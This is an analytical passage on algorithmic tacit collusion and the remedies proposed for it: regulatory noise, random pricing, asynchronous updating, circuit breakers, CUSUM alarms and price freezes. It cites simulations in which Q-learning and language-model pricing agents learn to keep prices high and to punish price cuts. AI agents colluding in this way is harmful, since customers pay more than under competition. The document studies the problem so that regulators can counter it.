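The economist George Stigler (1964) argued that policing a collusive agreement is a problem of information, because each seller has to find out whether the others are secretly cutting prices. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) explains the difficulty with a dice game. With fair dice, a player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 will lose at least 20 about 8% of the time, so losing 20 is weak evidence of cheating. Losing at least 40 rounds out of 100 happens about 2% of the time, and losing at least 400 out of 1,000 practically never happens. Similarly, a seller whose sales drop needs more data to tell a rival's secret discount from bad luck, and the rival keeps profiting while the seller gathers it.

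In the two-seller market, if a rival notices a price cut after one period, the threat of a permanent price war sustains the monopoly price when the discount factor is at least 0.39. If the rival takes five periods to notice, the discount factor must be at least about 0.83.

Making the delay random weakens this effect. If the rival has a one-in-five chance of noticing in each period, the average delay is still five periods, but the discount factor needed falls to about 0.76. The undercutting seller sometimes escapes for much longer, but the rival may also punish it almost immediately, and patient sellers give early losses more weight.

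Sellers that reprice often can easily meet even a required discount factor of 0.83. In theory, if a firm discounts profits by 10% a year, the threat of a permanent price war would deter even a price cut that could stay hidden for nine years. Few agents would keep up a price war forever, but a shorter one can be enough. For very patient sellers, a war at the competitive price cancels the gain from a cut if the war lasts about two thirds as long as the cut went unnoticed. Delayed detection alone is therefore unlikely to make coordination unprofitable.

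Noise can also trigger price wars when no firm has cheated. In a 1984 model by the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter, firms choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which falls when a rival produces too much or when demand is weak. Firms hold back output while the price stays above a threshold and start a temporary price war when it drops below. They have to do this even when weak demand is the more likely cause, because otherwise a firm could produce too much and its rivals would attribute the low price to weak demand.

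As a rough calculation for the two-seller market, suppose the sellers can't see each other's prices directly, wrongly suspect undercutting in 5% of peaceful periods, and respond each time by charging the competitive price for ten periods. They would spend a third of their time in these price wars and so lose a third of their extra profit from coordinating. But with a δ of 0.95, neither would want to undercut as long as a real cut raised the chance of a price war from 5% to at least 17%. Noise on this scale would save customers money without ending the coordination.

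### Agents that learn despite the noise

Learning agents might find noise harder to handle than the perfectly rational firms in Green and Porter's model do. *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) tested this by putting two Q-learning agents into a version of that model. In each period, the market price was 300 minus total output, plus or minus a random demand shock of 10. Each agent chose among 15 output levels and remembered only the last market price. For about a third of the possible prices, an agent could not work out its rival's output.

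The researchers ran each of 1,000 sessions until both agents' strategies had settled. They compared these agents with others that could see their rival's output and measured average profits on the collusion index.

| What the agents could see | Constant demand | Demand shifts of 10 | Demand shifts of up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's last output | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Only the last market price | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

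Noise reduced coordination among the agents that saw only the price, but they kept most of the extra profit even when demand shifted by up to a sixth of its average. Under the smaller shifts, the index was still 0.73 for three firms and 0.67 for four.

Agents with such a short memory can't count how long a price war has lasted, so they can't follow Green and Porter's strategy exactly. Instead, they learned to track the war's progress by the severity of the punishment. After a low price, both agents raised their output, but by a small enough amount that the price recovered slightly. The higher price then led to a milder punishment, and so on until the market was back where it started. These price wars occurred whether a rival had deviated or demand had fallen, much as Green and Porter had described.

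Noise also has to change quickly to disrupt coordination. When Calzolari and colleagues made demand drift slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 from one period to the next, the index rose to 0.87. A regulator adding its own noise would therefore want to draw it anew every period.

As usual with Q-learning, the agents took hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. The noise was also present from the start of training, so the results don't show what would happen if a regulator added it to a market where agents already coordinate.

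### Blurring the data

Zhang (2025), in *Too Noisy to Collude*, proposes adding noise to the market data that pricing software uses. The idea comes from differential privacy, which hides individual records in a dataset by adding carefully measured random errors while keeping the overall statistics accurate.

Zhang's model has two sellers. Seller 1 sells a₁ − bp₁ + cp₂ units, where a₁ is its baseline demand, and seller 2's demand has the same form. Each seller knows its own baseline but relies on a pricing tool that both of them use for an estimate of its rival's. The regulator requires the tool to add an error drawn from a Laplace distribution, which usually gives small errors but gives large ones more often than a bell curve does. The model then has three steps:

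1. Each seller calculates its one-shot equilibrium price from its own baseline and the noisy estimate of its rival's.
2. The higher of the two prices becomes the target.
3. In every round, each seller closes a fixed share m of the gap between its current price and the target.

The third step adapts a model of belief averaging, in which people reach a consensus by repeatedly moving their opinions towards one another's. Zhang derives the number of rounds after which a seller is within a distance ε of the target, except with a small probability f:

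rounds = ln[ K × s × ln(1/f) ÷ ε ] ÷ ln[ 1/(1 − m) ]

Here s is the scale of the noise, and K = c/(4b² − c²) converts an error about demand into an error in price. Zhang also derives a maximum noise level, above which the noise would be too likely to harm honest sellers or their customers.

The formula shows that the noise adds little delay. Suppose both sellers have a baseline of 10, with b = 2, c = 1 and no costs, so the competitive price is 3.33. They close a fifth of the gap to the target in each round, and the formula gives how long they take to get within 0.01 of it with 95% confidence.

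| Noise scale | Rounds to reach the target | Average rise in the target price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 8 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 14 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 24 | 0.50 |

To be 95% sure that neither profits nor customers' benefits fall by more than 5%, the regulator can add no more noise than the smallest value in the table. The theorem shows that eight rounds are then enough for the sellers to coordinate, or 80 minutes if they reprice every ten minutes, though they might need fewer. Doubling the noise adds only about three rounds to this upper limit, because the limit grows with the logarithm of the noise.

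The last column shows a more basic problem. More noise raises the target on average, because the target is the higher of two noisy prices. Without noise, these two identical sellers would both charge 3.33 from the start, so the noise itself creates the disagreement whose length the theorem measures. The model also leaves out what usually sustains coordination, because its sellers neither punish price cuts nor resist a temptation to undercut. Zhang presents the paper as a preliminary draft and its proposal as a heuristic. The paper does not establish that noise would break up a coordinated market.

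The proposal also targets shared pricing services, where a regulator can order one company to add noise to the data it pools. In an article for ProMarket, Zhang suggests that an algorithm might receive a price of $5.20 or $4.80 when a competitor charges $5. This is easy to do inside a shared tool, but independent agents get much of their information from rivals' posted prices and can read the true price on a competitor's website.

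Sellers can also average out most of the noise. If a tool adds a new random error to each answer, the average of 100 answers has a typical error one tenth as large. Zhang replies that some noise remains after any finite number of queries, which is true but may not matter in practice. The tool could prevent this by giving the same noisy answer to repeated queries, but sellers could still average answers from different days if conditions change slowly.

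The same arithmetic applies to noisy reports of a rival's price. Suppose a seller in the two-seller market sees its rival's price with a typical error of 0.25, and the rival cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.662. The seller can't reliably detect this cut of 0.26 from a single reading, but the average of 16 readings has an error of about 0.06, which makes the cut fairly obvious. With a δ of 0.95, the threat of a permanent price war can deter cuts that stay hidden for up to 18 periods, so noise this strong would not stop the sellers from coordinating.

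Hiding the state of demand can even help sellers coordinate. In the earlier example of booms and slumps, two sellers with a discount factor of 0.55 could sustain a price of only 0.68 in a boom. If neither could see demand before setting its price, but both could still see each other's prices afterwards, they could sustain a price of 1.25 in every period, because they would no longer know when undercutting was most profitable. *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) lists several theoretical studies of how the precision of demand signals affects collusion. A regulator would need to know whether it was making sellers less certain about their rivals' conduct, which makes coordination harder, or about demand, which can make it easier.

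### Randomising what sellers charge

A regulator could instead require agents to charge a random price now and then. The best argument for this comes from a model by Douglas and colleagues, in which agents that never see a rival's price learn to charge the low price if they keep experimenting at a constant rate. Raising a language model's sampling temperature also adds randomness, and it was associated with less lockstep bidding in auctions simulated by Xu and colleagues.

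Random prices cost both sellers and customers money. Suppose a seller in the two-seller market normally charges 1.473, as does its rival, but sometimes has to charge a random price between 1.473 and 1.925. It loses about a fifth of its profit in those periods. If this happens 15% of the time, it loses 3% of its profit overall and its average price rises by about 0.03. Customers in a market that was already competitive would pay slightly more for protection they didn't need. However, the random prices would also help with a regret audit, which needs records of what an agent sold at prices it would not normally charge.

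Random pricing can also keep prices high. In the main model of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, one seller priced at random and its rival learned to charge nearly the monopoly price. A regulator would therefore have to choose the range of random prices carefully, and randomising below the usual price would be safer for customers than randomising above it.

Gal (2023), in *Limiting Algorithmic Coordination*, proposes a more direct intervention called a disruptive algorithm. A regulator or consumer association would pay one seller to charge lower, perhaps competitive, prices for a time. Gal describes this as supply-side noise that imitates the arrival of a maverick competitor. The other agents should then lose so many customers at high prices that they lower their prices.

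In the two-seller market, the subsidised seller would charge 1.473. Its rival would earn 0.118 by staying at 1.925, but 0.2229 by matching the lower price. Once the rival matched, the subsidised seller would need a subsidy of 0.1146 per period to make up for its lost monopoly profit. Customers would gain about 0.39 per period, more than three times the subsidy.

Gal expects firms to volunteer because each would worry that a rival might take the money first. The regulator could auction the role to keep the subsidy small, and keep its duration secret so that the other sellers couldn't simply wait. Gal sets three conditions for success:

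- **Capacity.** The disruptor must be able to serve many of its rivals' customers, or rivals must at least be unable to tell that it can't.
- **Similar products.** If customers are loyal to particular brands, the disruptor has to cut its price much further to attract them.
- **Time.** The product must stay on the market for longer than the disruptor needs to expand.

Gal also acknowledges that the scheme could discourage investment, distort prices by overshooting, and require technical skills that regulators may lack. Gal recommends simulating the scheme before using it, and does not necessarily advocate adopting it.

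A disruptive algorithm doesn't need to be random. It works because a real competitor is taking customers, and learning agents should respond to that whether or not randomness can confuse them. But prices may rise again when the subsidy ends. Calvano and colleagues' agents returned to their old prices within a few periods of a temporary cut, so the subsidy would probably have to last long enough for the agents to unlearn their old pricing strategies.

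### What happens when agents update at random times?

Most simulations make agents change their prices at the same moment or in strict turns. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) instead gave each of two Q-learning agents a Poisson clock, which rings at unpredictable moments but at a steady average rate. When an agent's clock rang, it changed its price, and the other agent changed its price at the same moment with probability q. They used the same demand and costs as in the two-seller market.

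The synchrony parameter q runs from 0, where the agents practically never update together, to 1, where they always do. It can represent how often one agent spots a rival's update and immediately reprices, or how often an event such as a rush of customers prompts both to reprice. A marketplace that decides when sellers' price changes take effect could set q itself.

The researchers tested three kinds of agent:

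- **No state.** The agent sees only its own prices and profits.
- **Average price.** The agent also sees the average price its rival has charged since the agent's own last update.
- **Current price.** The agent sees what its rival is charging at the moment it updates.

Random timing worked best against agents with no state. At q = 0, their collusion index was about as low as in a competitive market, and it rose as q increased. The proposed explanation uses a simpler case with only a high and a low price. When both agents charge the low price, its estimated value gradually falls until the high price looks better. If they update together, they can switch to the high price at the same time and find it profitable. If they update separately, the first to switch sells little while its rival stays low, so it learns that the high price earns less.

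To illustrate the effect, the researchers had a pair of these agents make 100,000 simultaneous updates, then gave each agent its own clock. In the one representative run they show, the agents alternated between cooperative and competitive phases before the change. Afterwards, the estimated values of both prices fell and the agents charged the low price most of the time.

More exploration usually lowered the index further. When agents explored very often, however, the index rose again because choosing at random led them to charge high prices more frequently.

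### Detecting punishment by matching responses

Agents that see a rival's price can learn to punish a cut, so the researchers needed a way to detect punishment automatically. Random clocks make this difficult because two agents can follow the same strategy at different speeds. Conjeaud and colleagues dealt with this as follows:

1. They trained ten pairs of agents for each value of q, with a million updates per agent, and then turned off exploration.
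2. They forced one agent to cut its price by a random amount and recorded both agents' next 30 prices. They repeated this several times for each pair.
3. They did the same with untrained agents, whose reactions depended only on their random starting values.
4. They compared every two recordings with dynamic time warping. This method stretches or compresses two price paths in time to line them up as closely as possible, then adds up the differences that remain.
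5. They grouped similar recordings with a clustering algorithm and checked whether the groups separated trained from untrained agents. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0 means no better than chance.

When agents updated together, the trained pairs reacted in very similar ways, with price cuts followed by low prices and then a recovery. When agents updated separately, the result depended on what they could see. The average-price agents showed hardly any punishment at low values of q, and their collusion index was barely above that of agents playing at random. For the current-price agents, the index stayed very high even when q was 0, and the method consistently found punishment.

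An agent that sees only a rival's average price since its own last update can mistake a large recent cut for a small adjustment. Suppose the rival charges 1.925 for four fifths of that time, then cuts its price to 1.662. The average is about 1.87, so the cut looks only a fifth of its true size. An agent that sees the current price sees the whole cut at its next update. Random timing delays when it can punish the rival but doesn't hide the cut, and delay alone does little to discourage patient sellers from coordinating. Klein's agents took turns, so they never updated together either, but each could see its rival's current price and many still learned to keep prices high.

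The average-price agents' index was barely above that of random play, which shows that they failed to learn coordination, but not that their customers paid competitive prices. The available prices ran from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price, so agents choosing among them at random would have an index of more than 0.4. Only the agents with no state came close to competitive prices.

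The evidence also comes from only two sellers, one learning method and, for the agents that saw prices, ten training runs per setting. Language-model agents could respond differently, although the DeepSeek agents described earlier also charged less when one of them could not see its rival's past prices.

The matching method could be useful beyond this experiment, because a monitor running probes needs to recognise both fast and slow price wars. But it requires many forced price cuts and a set of untrained agents for comparison. It could also pick up ordinary competitive replies, because it detects reactions that differ from random ones.

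### Who controls the clock?

Random timing works only if sellers can't undo it. An agent that watches a rival's website and reprices whenever the rival does will raise q by itself. The marketplace would have to delay publishing each price change by a random time, chosen separately for each seller.

Some sellers might welcome random timing. Conjeaud and colleagues quote a repricing company that advises clients to make their most aggressive price changes outside competitors' business hours, when those competitors are less likely to respond. Random timing makes it harder to predict when competitors will be slow to respond. But a long random wait could also keep sellers from responding to real changes, and leave a shop selling below cost after its supplier raises prices. Shorter waits would limit such losses, and a small delay might be enough, since the simulated effect came from separating the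 updates. The simulations don't test how agents would respond to a delay they could learn about.

Gal suggests a harsher use of random timing. Once a regulator detected coordination, it would randomly choose one seller and freeze its high price, while the others remained free to undercut it. Sellers would not know in advance which of them would be chosen, when, or for how long. If one of five sellers were chosen, with equal probability, and the freeze would cost that seller $1 million, each should be willing to give up as much as $200,000 in profit to avoid the risk.

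In the two-seller market, freezing one seller at 1.925 would let the other undercut it without an immediate response. But if the free seller expects a permanent price war afterwards and has a δ of 0.95, it would undercut only if the freeze lasted more than 18 periods. Gal accepts that agents looking several periods ahead may decide not to undercut, and calls the idea a thought exercise. The regulator must also identify coordination before imposing a freeze, so errors in its test would lead to mistaken or missed freezes. Random update times avoid that problem because they apply to everyone.

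### What fuel-price rules suggest

Fuel retailing offers real-market evidence on timing, although none of the rules below makes timing random.

| Rule | Effect on timing | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| FuelWatch, Western Australia, since 2001 | Stations change their prices at the same time, once a day | Most of the academic evidence cited by Conjeaud and colleagues points to higher prices and tacit collusion |
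| Germany's fuel-price transparency unit | Customers can compare prices, but stations choose when to change them | More competition, according to a study by Montag and co-authors that Conjeaud and colleagues cite |
| Austria's rule of 2009 | Stations may cut prices immediately but must wait 24 hours to raise them after a rival's price change | Gal describes the rule's purpose but gives no measured effect |
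| German rule studied in *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* | Daily price cycles fell from eight to one | Petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre |

The contrast between Western Australia and Germany fits the simulations, since prices were reportedly higher where stations had to update together. Conjeaud and colleagues use this contrast to argue against combining transparency with simultaneous updates. But FuelWatch also fixes each price for a whole day and makes the next change predictable, so any of these features could explain its effect. Economists and Australia's competition authority have also disagreed sharply about what that effect was. Under the German rule that reduced daily cycles, more regular pricing again coincided with higher margins, but this doesn't show that randomness would lower them.

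Austria's rule is meant to make stations reluctant to raise prices, because a station that raises its price first may lose sales to cheaper rivals for a day. But Gal notes that an algorithm will learn that it can't quickly reverse a price cut and may become less willing to make one. The rule could also prolong any price war, since both sides have to wait before raising prices again. Longer wars make undercutting more costly, which could help patient agents keep prices high.

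### Can customers see what agents cannot?

Randomness can confuse customers too. If prices change unpredictably, a customer who compares several shops may find a different price at the checkout. Sellers sometimes use random discounts to stop customers waiting for the next sale. Zhang warns that too much noise in the data could leave a corner shop charging $50 for coffee one morning and $0.50 the next.

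Hiding rivals' prices from sellers would be even worse for customers if customers couldn't see them either. Conjeaud and colleagues therefore suggest restricting how sellers collect prices, for example by regulating scraping, the automated copying of information from websites. A marketplace could show current prices to customers while giving sellers only averages over time. Combined with random update times, this would recreate the conditions in which simulated agents learned hardly any punishment. The restriction would be difficult to enforce, because a seller could have software visit the site as an ordinary customer and pass the current prices to its agent.

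## Would an automatic halt work when agents' prices converge?

Randomisation affects every seller all the time, whereas an automatic halt, or circuit breaker, acts only when a measurement crosses a preset trigger. Stock exchanges have used such halts for decades, and American electricity markets automatically replace bids that are too high. No published study appears to have tested an automatic halt on the prices of independent agents, whether in a simulation, a laboratory or a real market. The case for such a halt rests on these precedents, one related experiment with language models, and arithmetic.

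### How stock exchanges halt trading

American exchanges adopted market-wide halts after Black Monday in 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell more than 20%. The rules give traders time to gather information instead of selling in a panic. *Stock market circuit breakers*, a page on the US government's Investor.gov site, sets out the current triggers, which depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. Single stocks have their own rule, called limit up-limit down.

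| Halt | Trigger | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, levels 1 and 2 | The index falls by 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. | 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, level 3 | The index falls by 20% at any time | The rest of the day |
| Single stock | The best quote stays at the edge of the stock's price band for 15 seconds | Five minutes, with a possible extension of five more |

A stock's price band is centred on its average trade price over the previous five minutes, according to a regulatory notice published by Justia (2024). For example, a $25 stock could have a band from $23.75 to $26.25 (LULD Plan website). Nobody can trade outside the band, but the band moves with recent prices. The pause gives the price a chance to settle at a new level when there is real news about the stock.

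A band of this kind would miss a slow rise in retail prices. If two pricing agents raised their prices by 0.1% a day, they would go from the competitive price of 1.473 to the monopoly price of 1.925 in about nine months, without coming near the edge of a 5% band around recent prices. A halt for pricing agents therefore needs a benchmark that coordinating sellers can't raise.

### Does a nearby trigger speed up trading?

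Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues built a model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024) in which a halt prevents investors from selling shares they may no longer want. In the model, investors sell more aggressively as the market nears the trigger, and prices become more volatile.

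Halts are too rare to study directly. The American market-wide breaker tripped only once between 1988 and the start of 2020, then four times in ten days at the onset of the pandemic. Chen and his co-authors instead used trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 to measure how far the market was from the nearest trigger. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that as the trigger came closer, volatility and trading volume rose and further falls became more likely. This fits the model, although large falls may also unsettle traders for reasons unrelated to the halt.

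China fared worse with the market-wide breaker it introduced in January 2016, which had a 5% trigger. It tripped on two of its first four days, 4 and 7 January, and the authorities then abandoned it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts on those two days failed to stabilise the market and delayed prices from adjusting to new information. A smaller study, *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020), finds that the pull of individual stocks' price ceilings grew six-fold, by one measure, when the index came within about 3% of a market-wide trigger.

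However, in the model of Chen and colleagues, a halt can leave investors better or worse off, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risk or to speculate irrationally. Hui Chen told Vereckey that regulators should base triggers on a market's normal volatility and look for direct signs of malfunction instead of relying on price levels alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* also argues, from theory, that a volatility-based trigger would weaken the magnet effect.

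A stock halt interrupts a panic, which may pass within 15 minutes, but waiting does not lower prices that agents have coordinated, and those prices can be completely stable.

### How electricity markets replace a bid

A grid operator can't halt trading without turning off the lights. American operators instead check power plants' bids automatically and replace some of them before setting the price. Operators in New York, New England and the Midwest use versions of a conduct-and-impact test:

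1. **Reference.** The operator estimates what each plant would bid under competition, from its costs or from bids it made in competitive periods, with adjustments for fuel prices.
2. **Conduct.** It checks whether the plant's bid exceeds this reference by more than a set amount.
3. **Impact.** If so, it recalculates the market price with the reference in place of the bid.
4. **Replacement.** If the bid would raise the market price by more than a second set amount, the operator uses the reference instead.

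Under New York's general thresholds, a bid fails the conduct test if it is more than 300% or $100 per megawatt-hour above the plant's reference, whichever is lower. It fails the impact test if it raises the market price by more than 200% or $100, whichever is lower. Suppose a plant with a reference of $40 bids $150. Its limit is $140, so the bid fails the conduct test. If the market price would be $150 with that bid and $45 with the reference, the bid also fails the impact test, and the operator replaces it with $40. The limits are much tighter in places such as New York City, where transmission bottlenecks leave few competing plants.

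This is the closest working precedent for a halt on pricing agents because it targets market power. The operator doesn't have to decide whether a plant is coordinating, exploiting a shortage or running faulty software. It also doesn't need to see the reasoning behind the plant's prices, so the test works just as well on an opaque agent.

The method depends on information that retail regulators seldom have. A gas plant's costs depend largely on its fuel price and efficiency, and the market operator already runs the software that turns bids into a price. A marketplace would have to estimate both costs and demand. It would also need much tighter thresholds, because the monopoly price in the two-seller market is only 31% above the competitive price and would easily pass New York's general conduct test. If agents have coordinated since the market opened, a reference based on their past prices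 would be the coordinated price.

One simulation supports replacing only some sellers' decisions. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) studied language models that chose quantities instead of prices. The models sustained tacit collusion, with prices up to 200% above the competitive level. When the researchers forced a few dominant agents to choose the most profitable response to their rivals' current quantities, the collusion broke down and prices became more competitive.

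### What would the alarm watch?

Proposals for halting pricing agents usually base the halt on prices that move together. Reid and colleagues suggest triggers based on synchronised price moves, bids that reinforce one another, and correlated responses to supply or demand. Residual correlation could provide such a trigger, but prices often move together under competition too, and sellers can coordinate without moving their prices in step.

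Convergence is an even weaker signal. Two identical sellers each charge 1.473 when they compete and 1.925 when they coordinate perfectly. The gap between their prices is zero in both cases, so an alarm based only on this gap can't distinguish competition from coordination.

A better alarm would watch how far prices are above an estimate of the competitive price. Each day, the monitor calculates:

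z = (average price − estimated competitive price) ÷ usual day-to-day error in this gap

A single high reading could be chance, so the monitor adds up the evidence with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The British statistician E. S. Page introduced this method in 1954 for factory quality control. The running sum S starts at 0 and changes each day:

new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + z − k)

The alarm sounds when S passes a threshold h. The allowance k, often 0.5, makes S drift back towards zero in an ordinary market. Suppose the usual error is 0.10 and the estimated competitive price is 1.473. If two sellers settle at 1.646, z averages 1.73, so S grows by about 1.23 a day and passes a threshold of 5.1 on the fifth day. If they settle at 1.925, S passes the threshold on the second day.

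The running sum detects small, lasting increases much faster than a test that judges each day separately. If both have a daily false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the running sum takes about ten days on average to detect a rise as large as the usual error, compared with about 55 for the separate daily test.

### Ten false halts a day

At a daily false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a marketplace that watches 10,000 competitive markets will wrongly halt about ten of them a day. Each market has about a 31% chance of at least one false halt in a year. If every halt lasts a week, about 70 competitive markets will be halted at any time.

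If 1% of the markets are coordinated and the system halts each of them once during the year, it will make 100 correct halts and about 3,600 false ones, so fewer than 3% of its halts will be correct.

A higher threshold helps more than one might expect. In ideal conditions, with independent and normally distributed errors, the false-alarm rate falls roughly exponentially as the threshold rises, while the delay grows only in proportion to it:

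| Threshold | Daily false-alarm rate | False halts among 10,000 competitive markets | Average time to detect a rise of one usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 0.1% | 10 a day | 10 days |
| 7.4 | 0.01% | 1 a day | 15 days |
| 9.7 | 0.001% | 1 every ten days | 20 days |

Coordinated prices may last for years, so it is clearly worth waiting an extra ten days to avoid 99% of false halts, although a stock exchange facing a crash couldn't wait that long.

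The quality of the cost data matters more than the choice of alarm, because a higher threshold doesn't fix a wrong benchmark. Suppose both sellers' costs rise by 0.10 and the monitor misses the increase. The competitive price rises by about 0.09, so z averages 0.9 and the monitor falsely halts the market after about 13 days. Raising the threshold to 9.7 delays the false halt by only 11 or 12 days. Errors that drift slowly from day to day also produce more false alarms than the table shows.

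### Which price applies during a halt?

Stopping all price changes is the obvious way to halt pricing agents, but it is probably the worst because the authority would be enforcing the coordinated price. If two sellers are both charging 1.925, the halt keeps their prices there and prevents either from undercutting the other.

Stopping sales would be worse still for customers. Consumer surplus is the value customers place on what they buy minus what they pay. In the two-seller market it is 0.715 per period at the competitive price and 0.327 at the monopoly price, so coordination costs customers 0.388. Stopping sales once prices reach the monopoly level would cost them the remaining 0.327.

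The table compares the options in a market where both sellers charge 1.925 when the alarm sounds.

| Action during the halt | Resulting prices | Customers' gain per period |
|---|---|---|
| Stop all sales | None | −0.33 |
| Freeze both prices | 1.925 and 1.925 | 0 |
| Freeze one price, and the other seller undercuts it | 1.925 and 1.662 | 0.13 |
| Force one seller to give its most profitable reply, and the other adapts | 1.64 and 1.55 | 0.28 |
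| Set both prices at the competitive level | 1.473 and 1.473 | 0.39 |

The fourth row resembles the intervention by Deshpande and Jacobson, which doesn't fully restore competition. A patient rival can learn that the regulated seller will always follow it, and then charge more than the competitive price. The earlier example of a slow seller and a fast one had the same outcome.

Returning to an earlier price would work well if the authority could find a competitive one. But the older that price is, the more likely it is that costs have changed. If unit costs have risen from 1 to 1.195, two sellers forced back to the old price of 1.473 would each earn 35% less than they would under competition at the new cost. If costs had risen above 1.473, they would lose money on every sale.

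A gentler rule would let sellers cut prices during a halt but not raise them, so they could still compete. But a seller that undercut its rival could start a price war in which neither could raise its price again until the halt ended. That would give patient agents another reason not to undercut.

Restarting is also harder than on a stock exchange, where traders can submit new orders during a pause and show what they now think a share is worth. A marketplace that freezes prices learns nothing about what the agents would charge without the freeze, so it has to restart after a fixed time or after a review. If the agents haven't changed, those that were charging 1.925 will charge it again and trip the alarm within about two days.

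Even a halt at the competitive price might lower prices only while it lasted, unless the agents learned something new from it. In the fully collusive strategy that Eschenbaum and Meylahn mapped, agents who both charge the competitive price move to the monopoly price in the next period.

### Resetting, retraining and human review

Before restarting the market, an authority could order sellers to erase what their agents had learned. For Q-learning agents, this means clearing the table of estimated profits. The agents would then have to experiment again, and customers would pay the high prices that the agents set at random.

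The agents might also learn to coordinate again after a reset. Calvano and colleagues' agents would need about 16 years to do so if they changed prices every ten minutes. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports that a newer learning method can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or just under a year at that rate. In 36% of its simulations, the agents had learned punishments that made one-period price cuts unprofitable. A reset might therefore protect customers for years or only for months, depending on the kind of agent.

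For language-model agents, the effect of a reset could wear off within days. A seller can erase an agent's notes and price history, but the model and its instructions stay the same. Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 agents started every run without notes and still reached prices above the competitive level within 300 periods, which would take about two days if agents set prices every ten minutes.

The authority could instead change what the agents are trained to maximise. Beneke and Mackenrodt, in *Remedies for algorithmic tacit collusion*, argue that ordering changes to pricing software is more practical than ordering people to stop reacting to one another. An agent's reward could include the penalty for a prohibited outcome, making that outcome unprofitable. Beneke and Mackenrodt warn that removing a forbidden input may not help, since an agent can infer its rivals' reactions from changes in its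 own sales. A penalty also requires an estimate of competitive prices, so it has the same benchmark problem as the alarm.

The market could also be restarted with different kinds of agent. In experiments in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, setting language-model agents against Q-learning agents broke up the coordination. Mixing language models from different developers is less promising. *Institutional AI* found no evidence that such mixtures reliably disrupted collusion, which agrees with the mixed-market results in *Who Leads and Who Collects*.

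Human review could prevent some of the mistakes. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes tiered interventions for markets of AI agents. Mild ones would raise transaction costs or limit how often particular agents can act, and the most severe would pause all non-essential activity. A halt would automatically send the case for analysis, and normal activity would resume once analysts had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

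At the false-alarm rate above, reviewers would get 70 false alarms a week. If each took one analyst a working week, the authority would need 70 analysts for these alone. It would also have to decide what sellers could charge while they waited. Except in emergencies, it would be better to review an alarm before intervening, because a few more weeks of high prices usually do less harm than thousands of mistaken halts.

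### Freezing one seller's price

Gal's price freeze would hold one seller at its high price while rivals undercut it. It adapts a 2002 proposal by the legal scholar Aaron Edlin against predatory pricing, in which a dominant firm cuts its price to drive out a competitor and then raises it again. Edlin proposed freezing the dominant firm's price after a cut, which would make temporary cuts more expensive. Gal's freeze would punish a high price instead of a low one.

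The frozen seller can't change its price, quality, service or terms, but it may sell as much as it can. The regulator could be more likely to freeze a seller that usually leads price increases, rather than choosing purely at random. Gal hopes the threat of a freeze will also lower prices in advance.

Suppose the regulator freezes seller 2's price at 1.925 in the two-seller market. Seller 1 then earns the most by charging 1.662, the undercut from the original example, and its profit rises to 0.4117. Customers gain 0.13 per period, a third of what coordination was costing them. They don't get the full benefit of competition because seller 1 has only one high-priced rival to undercut.

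The earlier calculation, that a freeze must last more than 18 periods to make undercutting worthwhile for seller 1, assumes that a permanent price war follows. The price wars between Calvano and colleagues' agents were much shorter, and cost the seller that had cut its price somewhat less than one period's profit. If seller 1 expected a war like that, a freeze of about four periods would be enough, because undercutting earns it 22% more in each period of the freeze.

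A learning agent may never discover this opportunity. It observes a rival charging 1.925 both before and during the freeze, so if it has stopped experimenting, it will keep charging 1.925. If it still experiments in 1% of periods and has 15 prices to choose from, it will try each price about once in 1,500 periods, or every ten days if each period lasts ten minutes. A single success may not change its behaviour, because a learning rate of 0.15 corrects only 15% of the error in its estimate.

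A language model could respond sooner if its prompt mentioned the freeze. But no published experiment seems to have tested this, and many language-model agents rarely change their prices once they settle. Grondin and colleagues held one simulated seller's price fixed just above the competitive level, so their results are weak evidence of how an agent would respond to a rival whose price was frozen high.

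The deterrent effect has the same weakness, because a freeze costs seller 2 nothing if seller 1 doesn't undercut it. Neither seller would then have a reason to lower its price in advance. Gal adds that the products must be similar, rivals must have enough capacity to serve the frozen seller's customers, and sales must be small and frequent.

A mistaken freeze would do relatively little harm, however. If both sellers are charging the competitive price, neither wants to change it, so a freeze costs nothing while conditions stay the same. If unit costs then rise to 1.195, the frozen seller earns only about a fifth less than it would if it were free to adjust, because its rival can still raise its own price. Freezing both sellers would reduce each one's earnings by 35%.

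Gal also discusses a variation suggested by the economist William Bishop in 1983, in which every seller submits a sealed price and the regulator freezes those prices for a long time. In the two-seller market, a seller that expected its rival to bid 1.925 could bid 1.662 and take customers from it, and the rival couldn't respond until the next round. If there were only one round, the only stable outcome would be for both to bid 1.473. If the rounds repeat, patient sellers could still coordinate in theory, but a trial-and-error learner would get only one observation per round. During the freeze, however, sellers couldn't pass on lower costs or respond properly to a new competitor.

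A proposal by Sagi would let sellers trigger the freeze by cutting their prices. Gal describes it in two incompatible ways. In one passage, rivals must keep their old high price, which would guarantee the price cutter a profit of 0.4117 for as long as the freeze lasted. That would give sellers a strong incentive to undercut, and the regulator wouldn't have to detect anything. In another passage, every seller must charge the new low price. Neither seller in the two-seller market would then cut its price, because it would lose margin without winning customers from its rival.

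### Would agents learn to stay below the trigger?

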